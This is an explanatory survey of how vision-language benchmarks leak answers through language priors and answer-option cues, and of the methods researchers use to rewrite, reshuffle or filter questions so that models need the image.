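The way VQA-CP divides its groups creates a new pattern, in which answers that are common for a question type in one set tend to be rare in the other. For example, yes/no questions have only two common answers, so if "yes" is usually correct for a question type in training, "no" is a good guess in the test. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) built three deliberately crude methods to measure how much a program could gain from exploiting this pattern.

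One method guessed answers at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to how often each answer occurred with that question type in training. It used no images and only the first few words of each question. Another method always gave the BUTD network's second choice instead of its first.

The last method changed BUTD's training by pairing questions with random images and penalizing the network for giving the original answer a high probability. The table's final column shows accuracy on 8,000 questions that were held out from VQA-CP's training set and had the same answer frequencies as the training questions.

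| | Yes/no | Numerical | Other | All | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 64.7% |
| Random guessing, reversed frequencies | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 31.8% | 24.4% |
| BUTD, second choice | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 30.9% |
| BUTD, random-image training | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 55.4% | 54.2% |
| RUBi | 68.7% | 20.3% | 43.2% | 47.1% | – |
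| Learned-mixin+H | 72.6% | 31.1% | 47.0% | 52.0% | – |

Random guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and numerical questions. A simple classifier can identify which of the three kinds of answer a question needs from its wording, with over 99% accuracy. A program could therefore guess at random on yes/no and numerical questions and answer the rest with an ordinary BUTD trained only on those. It would score about 57% overall, more than any method in the table, despite having no technique for making a network use the image.

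Most published methods didn't reverse the frequencies so openly, but their developers could still get the same result by accident. VQA-CP has no validation set (separate questions for choosing a method's settings), so nearly everyone chose settings by their test scores. With random-image training, a heavier penalty moved yes/no and numerical accuracy closer to what reversed guessing achieves. Choosing the penalty with the best test score therefore fits the method to the reversal.

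Developers usually checked for side effects by training a new copy of the network on VQA v2, but this check hid most of the damage. The complementary images in VQA v2 make "yes" and "no" about equally common, so there is much less of a prior to reverse. Random-image training lowered BUTD's accuracy by only 2.7 points in this check, compared with 10.5 points on the held-out questions from VQA-CP.

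Teney and colleagues recommended testing the same trained network under both sets of frequencies and comparing methods only on questions with other kinds of answer, where reversed guessing scores almost nothing. Some of the improvement remained on these questions. BUTD trained on them alone scored 46.0% on the VQA-CP test, and adding random-image training raised this to 48.0%. Unshuffling, an earlier method, raised its own baseline from 43.3% to 48.1%. These gains of two to five points are far smaller than the overall gains that had made the methods look successful.

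### When irrelevant image regions help as much as relevant ones

HINT and SCR aimed to improve visual grounding directly by further training BUTD to base its answers more on the image regions that people had identified as relevant. HINT took these regions from maps of where people had looked for the answer, and SCR took them from people's written explanations. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions. One version reversed the importance scores, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most relevant, and two others assigned the scores at random.

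| Regions treated as relevant | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Those people found relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Those people found irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, the same throughout training | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, new for each pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

BUTD scored 40.1% on VQA-CP v2 without any of this training. All eight versions gained about eight or nine points, and statistical tests showed no reliable difference between those trained with relevant, irrelevant and random regions. The versions also tended to get the same questions right and wrong.

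Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra training helped by making the network forget the priors it had learned. Its accuracy on the training set itself fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. To test this explanation, they designed a method that used no information about image regions at all:

loss = BCE(*P*, correct answers) + BCE(*P*, 0)

*P* is the network's list of scores, and BCE, or binary cross-entropy, measures how far the scores are from a target. The first term rewards correct answers as usual. The second pushes every answer's score toward zero, correct or not. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training questions raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 to 48.9%, about as much as HINT and SCR had. On VQA v2, where the priors stay the same, all three methods lowered accuracy.

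Networks trained with human annotations did rely on relevant regions more often than networks trained with irrelevant or random annotations. Even so, the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions only 30% of the time for HINT and 20% for SCR.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that such experiments underestimate the methods. The networks receive an object detector's description of the photograph instead of the photograph itself, and this description often misses or mislabels the relevant object. Training a network to rely on a region helps little if the description of that region is wrong. Reich and Schultz found that grounding methods could be much more effective when this information was accurate. Their result supports training for visual grounding, but it doesn't show that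 grounding caused the original gains on VQA-CP, since the networks also achieved those gains with random regions.

### Shortcuts that combine words and objects

VQA-CP changes only the link between a question's first words and its answer. A network may also use other words, or combine the question with a superficial feature of the image. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched the VQA v2 training set for such patterns. An object detector listed the objects in each photograph, and a program looked for combinations of words and objects that often went with a particular answer. One rule it found was to answer "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket. The rule was correct for 98% of the 667 training questions it matched.

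The program kept about 1.12 million rules. Around 90% of them combined words with objects, so a blind test would miss them. Such rules fail on unusual questions. For example, one photograph showed a racket, but the question was about the sports field in the background, and the correct answer was "soccer".

Dancette and colleagues then collected the 63,298 questions in the VQA v2 validation set for which every matching rule gave a wrong answer. They called this test VQA-CE, for "counterexamples". It leaves the training data unchanged, so it can be used on networks already trained on VQA v2. Dancette and colleagues retrained the earlier methods themselves, all with BUTD, so some scores differ from those reported elsewhere.

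| | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2, all questions | VQA-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 39.7% | 63.5% | 33.9% |
| RUBi | 44.2% | 61.9% | 32.3% |
| Learned-mixin+H | 52.1% | 61.2% | 34.3% |
| Learned-mixin+H with CSS | 59.0% | 53.6% | 34.4% |
| Random-image training | 55.4% | 63.3% | 34.4% |
| ViLBERT | – | 67.8% | 39.2% |

The four training methods gained between 4 and 19 points on VQA-CP v2, but none gained more than half a point on VQA-CE. Learned-mixin+H with CSS, which gained the most on VQA-CP v2, lost ten points on VQA v2 as a whole. Shortcuts may not account for all of BUTD's fall from 63.5% to 33.9%, because the counterexamples include fewer yes/no questions, which are easier to get right by luck.

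*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) covered more kinds of clue with VQA-VS. Each of its nine test sets is based on a different clue or combination of clues, drawn from the question type, the question's most informative words and the main objects in the image. The researchers chose the most informative word, such as "banana" in "What color is the banana?", by mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and an answer occur together than they would by chance.

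The training set keeps its original answer frequencies. For each clue, the test questions are grouped, and those with rare answers for their group are kept, as in GQA-OOD. A method can't do well by reversing the training frequencies, because the rare answers in the test are also rare in training, and there are usually several of them.

| | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-VS, ordinary test | VQA-VS, average of nine tests |
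|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 41.6% | 65.2% | 46.8% |
| BUTD with learned-mixin+H | 52.0% | 56.9% | 45.9% |
| BUTD with SSL | 57.6% | 64.8% | 45.6% |
| S-MRL | 37.2% | 62.0% | 42.7% |
| S-MRL with RUBi | 48.1% | 59.1% | 38.7% |
| LXMERT | 47.2% | 72.2% | 53.7% |

SSL balances the training data through an additional task, and S-MRL is a simpler network than BUTD. All three training methods helped on VQA-CP v2 but lowered the average score on VQA-VS. Learned-mixin+H improved on BUTD in only three of the nine tests, by less than one point each.

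Si and colleagues also measured the effect of choosing settings by test scores. SSL scored 0.24 points higher than BUTD when they selected the best version of each network using the nine test sets, but 1.18 points lower when they used a validation set with ordinary answer frequencies.

### Pretrained models

ViLBERT and LXMERT, both from 2019, did best on VQA-CE and VQA-VS without any special method against shortcuts. Unlike BUTD, they had learned to connect images and text from large collections before training on VQA. ViLBERT beat BUTD by 5.3 points on VQA-CE, and LXMERT beat it by 6.9 points on the nine tests of VQA-VS.

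Pretraining improved these networks on all kinds of question but barely reduced the gap between ordinary and unusual ones. ViLBERT scored 28.5 points lower on VQA-CE than on VQA v2 as a whole, compared with 29.6 points for BUTD. The equivalent gap on VQA-VS was about 18.5 points for both LXMERT and BUTD.

In later work on VQA-CP, Zhao and Jiang (2026) argue in *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias* that a question-only bias model can't capture the bias in counting. They found that networks represent quantity partly through the strength of certain internal signals, and that an overly common answer such as "2" distorts these signals on the visual side. Their method, VDB, therefore uses separate bias models for yes/no, counting and other questions, and the counting model also takes the image as input.

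VDB raised BUTD's score on VQA-CP v2 from 39.9% to 61.9%, about the same as the best competing methods from 2025. On numerical questions it reached 52.6%, only about three points above what Teney and colleagues got by guessing randomly. On questions with answers other than "yes", "no" or a number, it raised BUTD's score from 45.1% to 50.2%, which is better evidence of progress. Zhao and Jiang also used test-set scores to compare settings of the method, so the earlier objection to tuning on the test set still applies.

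The LXMERT results suggest that such methods can still help a pretrained network and may harm it less. VDB raised LXMERT's score on VQA-CP v2 from 46.3% to 71.7% and lowered its score on VQA v2 by only 1.4 points, compared with 5.4 points for BUTD. Zhao and Jiang argue that a network with better pretrained features already relies less on misleading patterns, so it loses less when training suppresses them.

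LXMERT is much smaller than current VLMs, and the evidence for larger models is less direct. Zhao and Jiang exclude larger models because they expect training on massive amounts of data to reduce the bias. Such training has not eliminated the bias. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) examined five open VLMs with 4 to 12 billion parameters and found that language priors could override the benefit of visual evidence. In two Gemma 3 models, a stronger prior made a correct completion less likely across 2,839 items, and the effect was no weaker in the larger model.

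*QIRL* (2025) likewise reports that language bias persists in large models, and adds that research on reducing it there has only recently begun. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025), for example, applies counterfactual inference to multimodal large language models.

VQA-CP is poorly suited to testing these models because it works only if researchers control which answers a model is trained on, and all its questions come from the public training and validation sets of VQA v2. Dancette and colleagues left ViLBERT out of their VQA-CP results because its pretraining had used balanced data. The training data of a current VLM that has trained on VQA v2 already includes many "What sport" questions with the answer "skiing", some of them from the VQA-CP test.

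## Writing questions and answer options that do not give the answer away

Test designers can control the wording of their questions, though not what a current VLM learned in training. Wording matters most in multiple-choice tests because the correct answer is always among the options, so a model can compare them for signs of which one is correct.

A model can guess the correct option without seeing the image or video if that option is longer or more specific than the distractors. For example, if the options for "Why did the man stop walking?" are "Rain", "Fatigue", "A noise" and "His dog had wrapped its lead around a lamppost", the last one is probably correct. The correct option may also appear in the same position too often, or be an answer that is right unusually often across the dataset, as Brown and colleagues found with books in CV-Bench.

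### Early evidence from Visual7W

Visual7W is a dataset of questions about photographs, each question with one correct answer and three wrong answers written by people. In *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016) trained a small network to judge whether an answer was correct for a given question and image. Given the question, the image and the answer options, it chose the correct option 67.1% of the time. A version given only the options scored 52.9%, more than twice the 25% expected from random guessing.

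Chao, Hu and Sha (2017), in *Being Negative but Constructively*, traced much of this score to how often each answer was correct. The people who wrote the distractors saw the question and the correct answer but not the photograph, and they seldom reused answers that were correct elsewhere in the dataset. On average, each correct answer in the training set was correct for 3.6 questions. With three distractors per question, it should have served as a distractor about 10.7 times if the writers had drawn evenly on the same answers, but it did so only 7.2 times. The researchers scored each option with a simple formula:

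score = *T* / (*T* + *D*/3)

*T* is the number of times an option was correct in training, and *D* is the number of times it was a distractor. An option that was correct 10 times and a distractor 30 times scores 0.5, and one that was only a distractor scores 0. Options that never appeared in training also score 0.5. Picking the highest-scoring option gave the right answer to 48.7% of the test questions.

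A long list of options can still give the answer away. The VQA dataset had 18 options per question, but Agrawal and colleagues note that "yes" was always one of them. A model can rule out "yes" when the question starts with "What color", and a program that answers "yes" to everything can choose it every time.

### Distractors that are correct somewhere else

Chao and colleagues proposed three rules for distractors. They should be plausible answers to the question, they should be plausible given the image, and they should be correct elsewhere in the dataset as often as the right answer is. A single distractor can rarely meet the first two rules together, because an answer that fits both the question and the image is usually correct. The researchers therefore combined two kinds:

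1. A program finds similar questions about other images and borrows their correct answers.
2. It also borrows the correct answers to other questions about the same image.
3. It discards any borrowed answer that contains the correct one, is contained in it or is too close to it in meaning.
4. It keeps three distractors of each kind, so each question has seven options.

For a photograph of a train on a sunny day and the question "What vehicle is pictured?", the first kind might include "A bus" and the second "During the daytime". Each is the correct answer to another question in the dataset, so a model can't rule it out by learning that it is never correct.

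The table shows how a network scored on Visual7W with each set of distractors.

| Input | Original | Same image only | Similar questions only | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 52.9% | 27.0% | 34.1% | 17.7% |
| Options and image | 62.4% | 27.3% | 55.0% | 23.6% |
| Options and question | 58.2% | 84.1% | 40.7% | 37.8% |
| Options, question and image | 65.7% | 84.1% | 57.6% | 52.0% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 14.3% |

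Distractors from the same image made the language shortcut much worse when used alone. Blind accuracy rose to 84.1%, and adding the image didn't help, because a model can reject "During the daytime" as an answer to a question about vehicles from the text alone. These distractors block a different shortcut, in which a model picks an option that matches the image without reading the question. Distractors from similar questions do lower blind accuracy.

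With both kinds of distractors, the visual gain rose from 7.5 to 14.2 points and the blind gap fell from 33.2 to 23.5, which is still large. A model can use the question to rule out most of the three same-image distractors, leaving about four real options instead of seven. The method helped less on the VQA dataset, where the visual gain rose only from 6.6 to 9.3 points, because "no" is the only sensible distractor when the answer is "yes".

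Borrowed distractors can be correct by accident. The program used a cutoff of 0.9 to exclude options too similar in meaning to the correct answer, but it scored "lady" and "woman" at only 0.632, below "cat" and "dog" at 0.857. "Lady" could therefore appear as a wrong answer when the correct one was "woman". Human accuracy on Visual7W fell from 88.4% to 84.1% with the new options. Chao and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of options, but ambiguous distractors may have contributed.

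### Shuffling the options

Placing the correct answer in a random position prevents models from scoring well by favoring one position. An October 2026 study of 3D reasoning asked models how many blocks made up an object shown from two sides. As a control, the researchers also offered five options, with the correct number always third. With the images, open models scored 39 points higher on average in this version than when they had to give the number themselves. Without the images, Gemma4-31B chose the third option every time and scored 100%.

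Some of the 39 points would have remained if the options had been shuffled, because random guessing among five options yields 20%. But the score of 100% came entirely from the layout. Gemma4-31B could get this score without having seen the test, because its habitual guess happened to match the designers' choice.

Shuffling the answer options does not change their content. A model can still pick the longest option, or the middle value if the distractors are always numbers slightly above and below the correct one.

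### Adding more options

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made *MMMU-Pro*, a harder version of MMMU. They removed questions that language models could answer from the text alone, then raised the usual number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o wrote the new distractors, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed the result twice. The score expected from random guessing fell from 24.9% to 12.8%. With the images, GPT-4o's score fell from 64.7% to 54.0%, and GPT-4o mini's from 55.3% to 39.9%.

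A simple model gives a sense of how much of the fall comes from fewer lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, its accuracy is

*k* + (1 − *k*) × *c*,

where *c* is chance accuracy. GPT-4o's 64.7% with four options implies that *k* is about 53%. With ten options, the formula then predicts 59.0%. Fewer lucky guesses would therefore explain 5.7 of the 10.7 points that GPT-4o lost. The other five points must have another cause. GPT-4o may have been eliminating weak distractors before, the new ones may be more tempting, or some of them may be defensible answers.

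We can't tell which it was from human scores, because nobody took the new version. Yue and colleagues estimated human accuracy from people's work on the original questions, assuming that someone who had solved a problem would still choose the same answer.

Extra options make a correct guess less likely but don't stop a model from recognizing the correct answer. One MMMU question asks for the five stages of a viral infection labeled A to E in a figure. Without seeing the figure, Llama-3-70B chose the option that listed the stages in their biological order. Six more options in the wrong order would not have changed its choice. Adding options can also create a new cue. If GPT-4o's distractors differ in style from those in the original exam, a model could learn to spot them and rule them out, leaving only the original four options.

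### Rewriting a question until a blind model fails

MicroVQA is a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, written by 12 biologists who spent 30 to 40 minutes on each. Their answers were long and had to be turned into short options. Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025), in *MicroVQA*, first took the usual approach of asking a language model to write five wrong options for each question. The wrong options were on average less than half as long as the correct answers. Without the images, three leading models of the time scored 82 to 88%.

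The answer options caused most of this. When the researchers gave GPT-4o some of the original questions without options, it rarely answered well.

A physician trained in writing medical exams then converted 50 questions by hand, and the researchers tuned a prompt to imitate the result. The distractors were now 87% as long as the correct answers, but the models still scored about 80% with the images. Making the options similar in length had removed only one cue. The next stage was a program called RefineBot:

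1. GPT-4o receives the question and options without the image and reasons step by step to an answer.
2. If the answer is wrong, the question stays as it is. If it is right, GPT-4o explains how it found the answer.
3. A second copy of GPT-4o reads the explanation and rewrites the question and distractors so that the same strategy no longer works.
4. A third copy checks that the question and correct answer still mean the same. If they don't, the attempt ends.
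5. The loop repeats up to five times, and the rewriter sees the explanations from all earlier rounds.

One question described "eye-ball" shaped features in an electron microscope image of a neuron and asked what caused them. GPT-4o correctly chose ice contamination because ice often forms round artifacts. The rewritten question called the features spherical, and the new distractors included air bubbles and clumps of protein, which can also look round.

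A question passed only if both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to answer it correctly in repeated trials. Questions that never passed kept their previous wording, and the biologists checked every final version. The table compares the first answer options with the final ones.

| | First options, with image | First options, blind | Final options, with image | Final options, blind | Final options, no image or question |
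|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.4% | 88.4% | 51.7% | 46.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.5% | 82.4% | 51.1% | 47.2% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1 | – | – | 52.8% | 49.2% | 37.7% |

The rewriting made the test much harder but did not clearly make it depend more on the images. Claude's visual gain rose from 3.0 to 5.7 points, while Gemini's fell from 6.1 to 3.9. Blind accuracy was still more than twice the 22% expected from random guessing. Claude scored 44.0% from the options alone, and adding the question helped by only two points, so the final options still contained strong cues.

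Burgess and colleagues argue that the questions do require vision. They examined 30 of Claude's mistakes and attributed half of them to misreading the image. They also point out that a lucky or educated guess can be correct even when only the image could confirm it. Both points are fair, and the small visual gain may partly reflect how poorly these models read microscope images. But mistakes in perception show only that the failed questions needed the image, and they give little evidence about the half that the models answered correctly.

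The method also disadvantages the models it uses. GPT-4o lost 41% of its score in the last stage, compared with 35% for o1, which took no part in the rewriting. The method also protects only against strategies that the blind models used at the time. Burgess and colleagues expect newer models to find new shortcuts and suggest running RefineBot again with those models.

Newer models still score well without the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and two other models on six benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro and MicroVQA. On every benchmark, each model earned more than half of its usual score without the images. These scores include lucky guesses, so they overstate what the models inferred from the text, especially when there are few answer options.

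Part of the problem may lie in how RefineBot tests questions. It tells GPT-4o that there is no image and asks for its best attempt. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did much worse when told to guess than when given the same questions as if an image were attached. A question can therefore pass RefineBot's check and still be answerable from the text. Asadi and colleagues also suspect that language models leave hidden patterns in the questions they write. If so, each rewrite could add new cues while removing old ones.

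### Asking for open answers

Removing the answer options eliminates any cues in them, but the question can still contain clues, and some answers are still more common than others. In the October 2026 study of 3D reasoning, one open-ended task was to count the visible floors of an object. Without the images, all three models tested answered "3" to every question and were right 43% of the time.

Open questions can even be easier to exploit than multiple-choice ones. When Brown and colleagues ran their Test-set Stress-Test on VSI-Bench, the text-only score rose by 13.6 points on multiple-choice questions and 21.9 points on numerical questions. The comparison is rough, because the two formats cover different topics and a number close to the correct one gets partial credit. But a model that has learned the typical size of a room can estimate it without a list of options.

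Open answers are also harder to grade. A program that requires an exact match rejects "lady" when the expected answer is "woman", and a language model acting as judge can make mistakes. Burgess and colleagues kept the multiple-choice format partly for this reason. In their early trials with open questions, GPT-4o tended to give vague answers that relied heavily on the text of the prompt.

### Four wordings for the same image

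Singla and colleagues tested how much the wording of a question matters by changing the questions while keeping the images fixed. For each of their 540 images, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions. It based the first on the original question, the second on a set of simpler questions about details of the image, the third on both the original question and simpler questions from a conversation about the image, and the fourth on the image alone. Eleven models answered the questions, and a language model judged whether each answer matched the reference.

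| | Original question, with image | Original question, blind | Written from image alone, with image | Written from image alone, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3% | – | 35.9% | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 8.7% | 42.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.8% | – | 38.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6% | – | 31.6% | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1% | – | 33.3% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58.9% | – | 27.3% | – |
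| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 3.7% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 47.2% | 7.0% | 13.2% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 45.7% | 5.6% | 12.6% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.2 11B Vision | 39.8% | 5.4% | 15.2% | 2.6% |

Every model did worst on the questions written from the image alone, and its scores on the other three new wordings fell between that score and its score on the original wording. Singla and colleagues reason that because the images hadn't changed, the drop must reflect how much each wording let models answer from memorized patterns in text.

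The blind scores don't support that explanation. Qwen3.5-9B lost 27.3 points between the original questions and those written from the image alone, but its blind accuracy fell by only 4.8 points, from 8.7% to 3.9%. The other 22.5 points came from a smaller gain from seeing the image. Losing every answer it could get from the text alone would have lowered the model's score only to about 61%. The text could still have helped the model choose an answer when the image was unclear, but a blind test can't measure that.

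Difficulty is a simpler explanation. Gemini was instructed to write extremely challenging questions that required several steps of reasoning. On a five-point scale of difficulty, Claude rated the original questions 2.50 on average and those written from the image alone 4.07.

Errors in the reference answers may also have contributed. Gemini drafted the answers, and human reviewers corrected 42.8% of them for the questions written from the image alone, compared with 12 to 22% for the other new wordings. The corrections improved the answers used for scoring, but such a high rate suggests that many of the questions were ambiguous or very hard to answer reliably, and reviewers can't fix an unclear question as easily as a wrong answer.

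The results show that these questions need the image, since the six open models tested without it scored only 1 to 9% across all five wordings, including the original.

In another experiment, the models received simpler questions about the same image, with the correct answers, before the main question. This raised accuracy by about 18 points on the two wordings built from such questions. Singla and colleagues take this as evidence that the main questions are answerable once a model has the right visual information. But the extra answers supplied some of that information as text, so the models needed to get less of it from the image.

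The researchers also tried to reduce reliance on text through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to each question and learns from the ones that earn higher rewards. They trained four versions of Qwen3.5-4B on 440 of the images, one version for each new wording. A correct answer earned 0.7 points, and using the requested format earned another 0.3.

| Wording used in training | Before | After |
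|---|---|---|
| Based on the original question | 22.2% | 39.3% |
| Based on simpler questions | 26.1% | 49.4% |
| Original question and conversation | 34.0% | 60.7% |
| Written from the image alone | 21.5% | 39.3% |

These scores are imprecise because they cover only the remaining 100 images. Part of the gain may also come from learning the answer format. A test on 200 questions from other sources is better evidence that the models had improved. The untrained model scored 40.9% on it, and the trained versions scored between 48.6% and 58.4%, with the version trained on rewrites of the original questions scoring highest.

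Singla and colleagues conclude that training can remove some of a model's reliance on text. Higher accuracy with the images doesn't establish this, because the reinforcement learning rewarded Qwen3.5-4B for correct answers however it reached them. When Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on questions in the style of VSI-Bench, its accuracy without the video rose almost as much as its accuracy with it. Comparing Qwen3.5-4B's scores without the images before and after training would show whether it had learned to use the images more or had only become better at answering this kind of question.

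## Removing questions that can be answered without the image

A designer can also delete a question that models answer from the text instead of rewriting it. Blind filtering has three basic steps:

1. Give one or more models the questions and options without the images.
2. Mark the questions that enough of them answer correctly.
3. Remove the marked questions.

The outcome depends mostly on which models take part and how many of them must be right before a question is dropped.

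### Filtering by vote

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, built MMStar from six older benchmarks with 22,401 questions in total. Eight language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, answered the questions without the images. The researchers kept a question only if at most two of the eight models got it right, which left 11,607. Three experts then chose 1,500 of these. They checked that each answer depended on the image and made sure the set covered six abilities equally.

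On the finished benchmark, the best of 22 language models scored 26.4% without the images, compared with 24.6% for random guessing. Chen and colleagues take this as confirmation that the questions require the images. However, eight of the models had been used to filter the questions, which partly explains their low scores. If all eight had guessed at random on four-option questions, they would have averaged 16.4% on those that survived, because the filter removes any that several models guessed correctly. Their actual average was 19.4%, and refusals to answer also lowered some scores. The other 14 models provide better evidence, although they were all fairly small.

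For MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues required more evidence before removing a question. They ran four open language models on each MMMU question ten times without the image, and required an answer even when a model responded that it needed the image. They removed a question if at least three of the models answered it correctly more than five times. They then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 from each of 30 subjects. Human reviewers removed 70 of these, mostly because they had little connection to their images, which left 1,730.

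Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck, but this rule keeps a question that two of the four models answer correctly every time. It also keeps questions that only stronger models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 858 of the 1,730 questions correctly without the images in the four-option version. If it chose at random whenever it couldn't work out the answer from the text, it worked out about a third of the answers.

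Refusals can also hide how many questions in a filtered test a model can answer without the visual input. VideoMME reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored less than 15% without the videos, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Zhang and colleagues got 41.4% from the same model by telling it to choose the most plausible option and not to refuse.

### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues designed B-Clean to filter an existing benchmark again for each new comparison of models:

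1. Ask every model in the comparison all the questions without the images and without mentioning that they are missing.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answers correctly.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any training set the benchmark has, then remove the questions it answers correctly too.
4. Test the original models with the images on whatever remains.

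They applied it to MMMU-Pro, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, a test with medical images, but skipped the optional third step.

| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 1,042 | 2,000 | 1,730 |
| GPT-5.1, correct blind | 456 | 877 | 829 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct blind | 468 | 984 | 858 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, correct blind | 335 | 758 | 772 |
| Questions left | 240 | 514 | 428 |

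No single model answered more than half of any benchmark blind, but together they eliminated about three quarters of each. Most scores with the images then fell:

| | MicroVQA, before and after | MedXpertQA-MM, before and after | MMMU-Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 76.0% → 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% → 22.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
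| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% → 23.2% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. The new order is uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by about five questions on MMMU-Pro. It is more informative that GPT-5.1 lost its earlier eight-point lead there.

The usual chance level doesn't apply after this filtering, because every model answered all the remaining questions wrongly without the images. A model that ignored the images and repeated those answers would score 0%, while one that ignored them and guessed again would score about 22% on MicroVQA. The scores of 15 to 23% on the filtered MicroVQA could therefore come from a mixture of repeated answers, new guesses and some real use of the images. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the scores only to compare the models used in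 the filtering. A model added later might still answer some of the remaining questions from the text.

### How many questions luck removes

Suppose three models guess independently on questions with five options, and every question really does require the image. Each model is wrong with probability 0.8, so all three are wrong on 0.8³ = 51.2% of the questions. Removing everything that at least one of them gets right would therefore delete 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of the test by luck alone. *DatBench* (2026) gives the general formula for *M* guessers and *N* options:

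share solved at least once = 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*M*

With ten models and five options, the share rises to 89%. A B-Clean comparison of many models could therefore remove almost every question, even from a perfect benchmark.

The overlap between the models' correct answers gives a rough idea of how much luck contributed to Asadi and colleagues' results. About 219 MicroVQA questions would have remained if the models' correct answers without the image had been unrelated, and up to 574 if the models had tended to answer the same questions correctly. In fact, 240 remained, so the models answered largely different questions correctly. Luck can't explain all of these answers, because GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about twice what random guessing would. On MMMU-Pro, 428 questions remained, compared with about 252 if the correct answers had been unrelated, which suggests that more of those questions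 contain clues that several models can use.

A stricter definition of "answerable" reduces the number of questions lost to lucky guesses. Ok, Kang and Lee (2026), in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*, remove a question only if at least two thirds of the models tested without images get it right. With three models guessing at random, this rule would remove 10.4% of five-option questions, compared with 48.8% if one correct answer were enough. But it also keeps any question that only one of the three models can answer from the text.

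Asking the same model several times also helps identify lucky guesses. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer each video question in a large training set ten times without the video. It was right at least once on 74.5% of the questions but all ten times on only 7.1%. Researchers can also reorder the answer options between attempts and require a correct answer each time. On a five-option question, a random guesser has a 4% chance of passing two attempts.

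Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, filter questions separately for each model, so one model's lucky guess doesn't remove a question for the others. Their ViSiP-Bench has 4,500 questions about unusual but real situations, such as water that appears to flow upward in a magic show. Filtering removed only 39 questions for GPT-5.5 and 381 for a very small model, the most for any model. The models are therefore scored on slightly different questions, which matters little here but would matter more on MicroVQA, where filtering would remove between a third and nearly half of the test for each model.

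Each model's remaining questions are ones it answered incorrectly without the image, so Ma and colleagues can also count how often it repeats the same wrong answer when it sees the image. GPT-5.5 answered 69.9% of its remaining questions correctly and repeated its earlier wrong answer on 26.0%. These repeats made up about 87% of its mistakes, compared with the third expected if its mistakes had been spread evenly over the three wrong options.

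### Iterative Bias Pruning

Blind filtering misses questions that models could answer only after learning the benchmark's patterns. To find these, Brown and colleagues use scores from their Test-set Stress-Test. Their method, Iterative Bias Pruning, works as follows:

1. Give each question a bias score, based on how well a text-only model answers it after training on other questions from the test.
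2. Remove a batch of the questions with the highest scores.
3. Train and score again on the remaining questions.
4. Stop after removing a set number of questions, or earlier if no remaining score is above a chosen threshold.

Scoring the remaining questions again matters because each removal changes what a model can learn. For example, removing many counting questions with the answer "2" makes "2" a worse guess for those that remain.

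The loop comes from AFLite, a method for filtering text datasets. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) trained simple classifiers on random subsets of a collection of about 47,000 common-sense questions. They discarded the questions that classifiers trained on other questions could answer most reliably, then repeated the process. These classifiers received the complete input, whereas Brown and colleagues' model receives only the text of a visual question.

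Brown and colleagues also produced VSI-Bench-Debiased, a smaller version of VSI-Bench, using hand-written filters for each type of question instead of the automatic loop. One filter targeted questions about an object's size when the answer was close to the average for that type of object. The filters removed 2,768 of 5,130 questions, or 54%.

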